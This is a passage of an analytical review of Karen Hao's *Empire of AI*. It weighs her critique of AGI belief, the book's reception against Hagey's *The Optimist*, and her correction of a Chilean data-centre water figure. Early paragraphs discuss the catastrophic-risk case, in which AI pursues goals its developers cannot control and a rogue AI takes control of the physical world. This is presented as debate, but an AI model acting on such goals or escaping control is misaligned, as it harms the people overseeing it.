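Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "quasi-religious" for several reasons. Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so nobody can say when a machine has matched it. Sutskever thinks the brain is a giant statistical model and that a big enough artificial one will be just as intelligent, but Hao points out that this is only a hypothesis. When she asked a Boomer how AGI would feed the hungry, he could suggest only cash payments, and did not say who would make them. She found Doomers equally vague about how a digital mind would take control of the physical world. She also cites a 2025 survey in which about 75% of AI researchers did not think the field was on a path to AGI.

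These are fair questions, but they do not rebut the technical case for catastrophic risk. That case requires only that AI systems be good at achieving goals and that developers be unable to reliably control which goals those are, so it does not depend on a definition of human intelligence. The echo chamber Hao describes in San Francisco may explain why people believe in the danger, but it does not show that they are wrong. As many as a quarter of the researchers surveyed may disagree with the rest, which looks more like an open scientific question than a creed.

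Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* responds directly to the case for existential risk, arguing that a rogue AI would run into physical limits and that researchers would have several chances to stop it. Hao told Scientific American that she does not believe AI will develop agency of its own, but she did not explain why.

The Doomers also agree less than Hao's image of a shared bible suggests. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which she dismissed as "squarely doomer rhetoric". In *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's reviewer wrote that most safety advocates expect a superintelligence to seek world domination but disagree about whether it would wipe out humanity. The mainstream safety organisations think the book's proposed policies are unworkable.

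Hao's reply to the safety community is mostly about the effects of its warnings. She told Big Think that she welcomes its new interest in environmental harm, but that talk of extinction gives companies a reason to keep tight control and distracts the public from present damage. She said some Doomers admit that they tried to slow the technology down but sped it up instead. The history in chapter 10 supports her on this point. She has less evidence that the warnings distract the public, citing only the heavy press coverage of one book.

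Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers about their beliefs, shares Hao's concern that a handful of builders steer the technology. But she told Qureshi in June 2026 that editors almost always ask her "But isn't it just marketing?", and that this suspicion has become a bias. When companies, academics and independent experts all warn of the same danger, such as cyberattacks, she thinks it is probably real. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to the attention AGI receives but still take long-term risks seriously. Hao could likewise keep most of her criticism without calling the fear of those risks a faith.

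### The position in late 2026

In June 2025 Hao told Democracy Now! that executives were laying people off because they perceived AI as capable, not necessarily because it could do the work. In January 2026 she told The Intercept that the industry was in "a huge bubble". AI has improved a great deal since then. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Also in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem, with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

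Both results are evidence against the idea that AI's abilities are mostly a matter of perception, and they make it much harder to dismiss the belief in machines that automate research as mere faith. If anything, they give the Doomers more reason to worry. Still, neither result settles what intelligence is, and OpenAI's agents failed at or needed help with more than half of those tasks.

Her doubts about money are harder to test. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Its staff evidently find the technology useful, but they get it from their employer, so the figure doesn't indicate whether customers will ever pay for $10 trillion of data centres. The industry could be overspending on AI even if the technology proves very valuable.

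Progress of this kind does not raise the Kenyan workers' pay or help the writers whose books trained the models. It also makes Hao's question about control more urgent, because a few companies' decisions matter more if their technology works. Garrison Lovely starts from that point in his 2026 book *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he takes seriously the companies' ambition to replace human labour and treats it as a problem of political economy.

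Hao still prefers local AI projects. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she told Mahale in August 2026, in *How the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that asked its community for permission, then built a speech recogniser from a few hundred hours of donated recordings. Johnson was not persuaded that such projects could compete, since OpenAI also began with generous aims and then found it needed enormous sums. His objection is stronger now that the expensive systems are producing new mathematics.

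## What praise and criticism did the book draw?

Shortly before *Empire of AI* was published, Altman posted that some books about him were coming out and that people should read the two he had taken part in. Hao told Big Think that there were only three, so he was "basically telling people not to read mine". Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, was evidently one of the two, since Altman gave her access to himself, his family and his friends, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* (2025).

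Hao said the post brought her book a lot of attention. By her account, OpenAI had made no other response by late 2025, though she suspects it of trying to draw attention away from the book with a steady run of press releases and good news. NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025) ends with a note that OpenAI did not answer the network's request for comment. So the public does not know which of Hao's facts, if any, the company disputes.

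### Two books about one firing

Hagey's *The Optimist* and Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on the same day, 20 May 2025, and several critics reviewed them together. Hagey drew on more than two hundred interviews, according to her publisher, W. W. Norton. The Economist called her book "the authorised version", though not a hagiography, and thought that Hao's lack of access gave her account "more bite". It said the two writers differ most on whether pursuing superintelligence excuses how Altman went about it. Hagey attributes some of his behaviour to a dislike of conflict and to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast, while Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission.

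Transformer's *Book Review* preferred Hagey's book, which is more than a hundred pages shorter and keeps to Altman's life. Hagey describes how senior managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, complained to its board that he sometimes said untrue things, and a dozen of them wanted him replaced as chief executive. That history makes it seem less likely that the OpenAI directors' complaint arose from one bad year. But the reviewer thought Hagey was too quick to give Altman the last word, particularly on the scandal over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, where Hao was "unsparing".

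Transformer found that Hao corroborated virtually everything about the firing in Hagey's book and often added to it. It concluded that the two books had finally settled the matter. That conclusion was too confident, because very few people knew why the board acted and both reporters must have relied on many of the same ones. Their agreement is good evidence that each reported her sources faithfully, but weaker evidence that the sources were right.

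### The reporting

Even critics who disliked Hao's conclusions admired her reporting. Transformer called it "exemplary". Deck described her history of the company as "forensic and comprehensive". In *AI will kill us/save us*, a review for *Australian Book Review*, Judith Bishop found the scenes inside OpenAI, including those of Altman's removal, "vivid and credible". Hao's website quotes Benjamin Wallace-Wells of *The New Yorker*, who thought her reporting inside the company "exceptional", and Mat Honan of *MIT Technology Review*, who praised the reporting and the "big ideas". Honan is a former colleague of Hao, who was the magazine's senior editor for AI.

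Some of the praise for *Empire of AI* also applied to Hagey's *The Optimist*. Tim Wu reviewed the two books together in *The New York Times*. Penguin Random House uses his phrase "excellent and deeply reported" to advertise Hao's book, and Opex Society's page for *The Optimist* uses it to promote Hagey's. *The Economist* also called both books "deeply researched, gripping".

Most reviewers could not check what Altman said to Sutskever in private, so when they call such scenes credible, they are mainly judging how the scenes read. Bishop could check a different part of the book against her seventeen years at Appen, a company that supplies data workers to AI developers. She did not work in the division Hao describes, but what she saw from a distance supported Hao's claim that the business treated such workers as "disposable".

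Reformed Journal's 2026 review, *The rules don’t apply. We’re not a typical company*, treats the firing as central to understanding the whole book. Its title comes from an OpenAI executive's explanation of why the company had bought a talk show. The reviewer thinks Hao makes Altman's quick return look unsurprising, because he and his company had long presented themselves as exceptions to ordinary rules. He also cites the appointment of Larry Summers to the new board. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on Summers's connections with Jeffrey Epstein in May 2023, six months before OpenAI made Summers a director. Summers gave up the seat in autumn 2025. His appointment raises doubts about how carefully OpenAI chose its new directors, but it isn't evidence about whether the previous board was right about Altman.

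### The argument

Opinion of the wider case against OpenAI was much more divided. Deck found it compelling and thought it centred on OpenAI's pursuit of scale. He noted that Hao says little about earlier technology companies that grew in a similar way. Facebook and others signed up users in poorer countries without paying for the safety measures needed to protect them, so OpenAI was not the first to resemble a colonial power. Wallace-Wells was persuaded that the public should think less about whether AI is sentient and more about labour and the environment. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment" but found its remedies, such as public education and stricter rules on transparency, "a little rudimentary".

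The Economist accepted Hao's concerns about Altman but thought she "goes too far" in likening AI laboratories to colonial empires. Transformer was harsher, calling her arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy". Its strongest objection is that most definitions of AGI depend on what a system can do, so her doubts about defining intelligence miss the point, and that she never asks how such a system would affect the economy. The reviewer also complained that she favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but says almost nothing about the harm people do with them.

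Transformer's historical objection is less convincing. Hao argues, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that technological revolutions tend to set back people without power. The reviewer replies that technology has, over time, raised life expectancy and cut child mortality in every section of society. Both claims can be true, because gains that arrive two generations later do little for a worker who loses a livelihood, and Hao is concerned with who is harmed in the meantime.

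Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, by a writer who likes the new tools, points out that the book barely covers the people who use them. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and many pay OpenAI for them. Anyone weighing the industry's harms also needs to consider what these users gain, even if it is less than they think.

### The prizes

The National Book Critics Circle gave *Empire of AI* its 2025 award for nonfiction in March 2026, and the New York Public Library gave it the Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism the next month. Hao's website also lists a Los Angeles Times Book Award, a Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. *Scientific American* put the book on its list of the best nonfiction of 2025, and *Time* put Hao on its TIME100 AI list for the same year.

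According to Hao's site, the *Financial Times* was among several publications that chose *Empire of AI* as one of their best books of the year. The newspaper also longlisted it for its 2025 Business Book of the Year award, which Hao does not include among the prizes she has won.

### A water figure a thousand times too high

Hao corrected a serious mistake in the book before the two awards in spring 2026. Chapter 12 describes a campaign against a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. In a filing to the country's environmental agency, Google put the centre's use of drinking water at 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, which she took to be the residents' consumption in 2019, and got 1,045. She therefore wrote that the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's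 population of about 88,000.

Masley noticed in November 2025 that this could not be right. Sharing 5,097,946 litres a year among 88,000 people gives each about a sixth of a litre a day. An adult needs at least two litres a day to drink, and the average Chilean uses about 180 from the public supply. He suspected that the figure was really in cubic metres, of 1,000 litres each. A document on the local water system supported this. It gave a total of about 54 million cubic metres for the whole service area, and Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of the demand. With the right unit, each resident used about 159 litres a day, and the ratio was 1.045 instead of 1,045.

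Another figure in the same chapter could have exposed the error. A few pages later, Hao wrote that a data centre planned for Uruguay would use two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. At that rate, the Chilean centre's 169 litres a second, a little under four million gallons a day, would supply about 106,000 people, but the sentence about Cerrillos implied 88 million.

Hao and Masley disagree about how the mistake began. The figure came from the municipal water utility's reply to a freedom-of-information request. In her correction of 17 December, Hao (2025) wrote that the utility's document presented its figures as litres ("litros de agua") when they were in cubic metres. Masley says the figures had no unit. The passage that Hao translated for him in November probably explains why their accounts differ. The utility first repeated the request, which asked for litres, and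 then answered in cubic metres, in a table of "amounts" that named no unit.

The error began there, but Hao had a chance to correct it before publication. She told Masley that the numbers had seemed strange to her. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, asked the utility whether it had meant cubic metres and never got an answer. They then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the number, and Hao printed it. Her four fact-checkers did not correct it either. Hao repeated the claim in her interview with Hendrix, and Bishop repeated it in her review. In the December note, Hao took "full responsibility" and accepted that she would have avoided the error by checking whether the document's numbers made sense.

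In the corrected sentence, the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley had a second objection, which Hao did not accept. The 169 litres is the most Google would have been allowed to draw, and companies ask for enough to cover the hottest days with every machine running. Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon, with a permit of about the same size, used only a fifth of it. On that basis Masley estimated that the Chilean centre would have used about 0.22 times as much water as the residents, which led to his claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

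Hao replied that scientists have not agreed on what discount to apply to an unbuilt centre, so any choice would be speculation. She added that companies can ask for more water later, as when Amazon sought 48% more for three existing centres in Aragon, Spain. Her caution about the discount is reasonable, and one site in Oregon is weak evidence for Masley's estimate. But the new sentence still compares a legal maximum for the centre with what residents actually used, and the word "could" does not make that difference clear enough.

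Hao also corrected her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers at the University of California, Riverside, whose study she cited, gave that range for withdrawals, meaning all the water taken from a source. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw. The study's figure for consumption, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. Hao's corrected sentence refers to water "use" and makes clear that some of the water goes to generating electricity. Masley calculated that only about 3% of the original total would be drinking water used inside data centres. Few readers would have guessed this from Hao's emphasis on "potable—yes, potable" water.

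His remaining objections concern scale. Hao reported that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. Masley calculates that 14 acres of Iowa corn need about as much. He also complains that she gives no figure for Arizona. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, data centres use about 0.12% of the water and golf courses use 3.8%. These comparisons would have helped her readers, though Hao did tell them that the Iowa centres took 6% of their district's water that month. County or national percentages can also hide a shortage in one town during a drought. Hao did not answer these points individually, and her two corrections do not address them. Masley nonetheless praised her the next day for fixing what he considered the two major errors.

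### What the error means for the crisis chapters

Hao's account of the firing is based on interviews, messages and internal memos, and very little of it depends on calculations. The missing unit in a Chilean table therefore has no bearing on whether Murati complained about Altman.

How the mistake got into print is more worrying. Hao doubted the number and asked the utility about it. When it did not reply, she relied on people who agreed with the number but may have got it from the same source. She could have checked it herself by calculating how much water it left for each resident. Reporting on a secret boardroom decision carries the same risk, because several people can sincerely confirm a story that started with one of them. This could easily happen at OpenAI, where Sutskever's memo included screenshots from Murati. Readers also can't check an account of a private phone call with simple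 division, as Masley did with the water figure.

Transformer, *The Economist*, Deck and Bishop all discuss the firing, and none alleges a factual error in Hao's account of it. Masley examined only what she wrote about water. The lack of alleged errors is only modest support for the crisis chapters, because the reviewers had little besides Hagey's book to compare them with. OpenAI could identify mistakes far more easily, but by late 2025 it had not publicly pointed out any.
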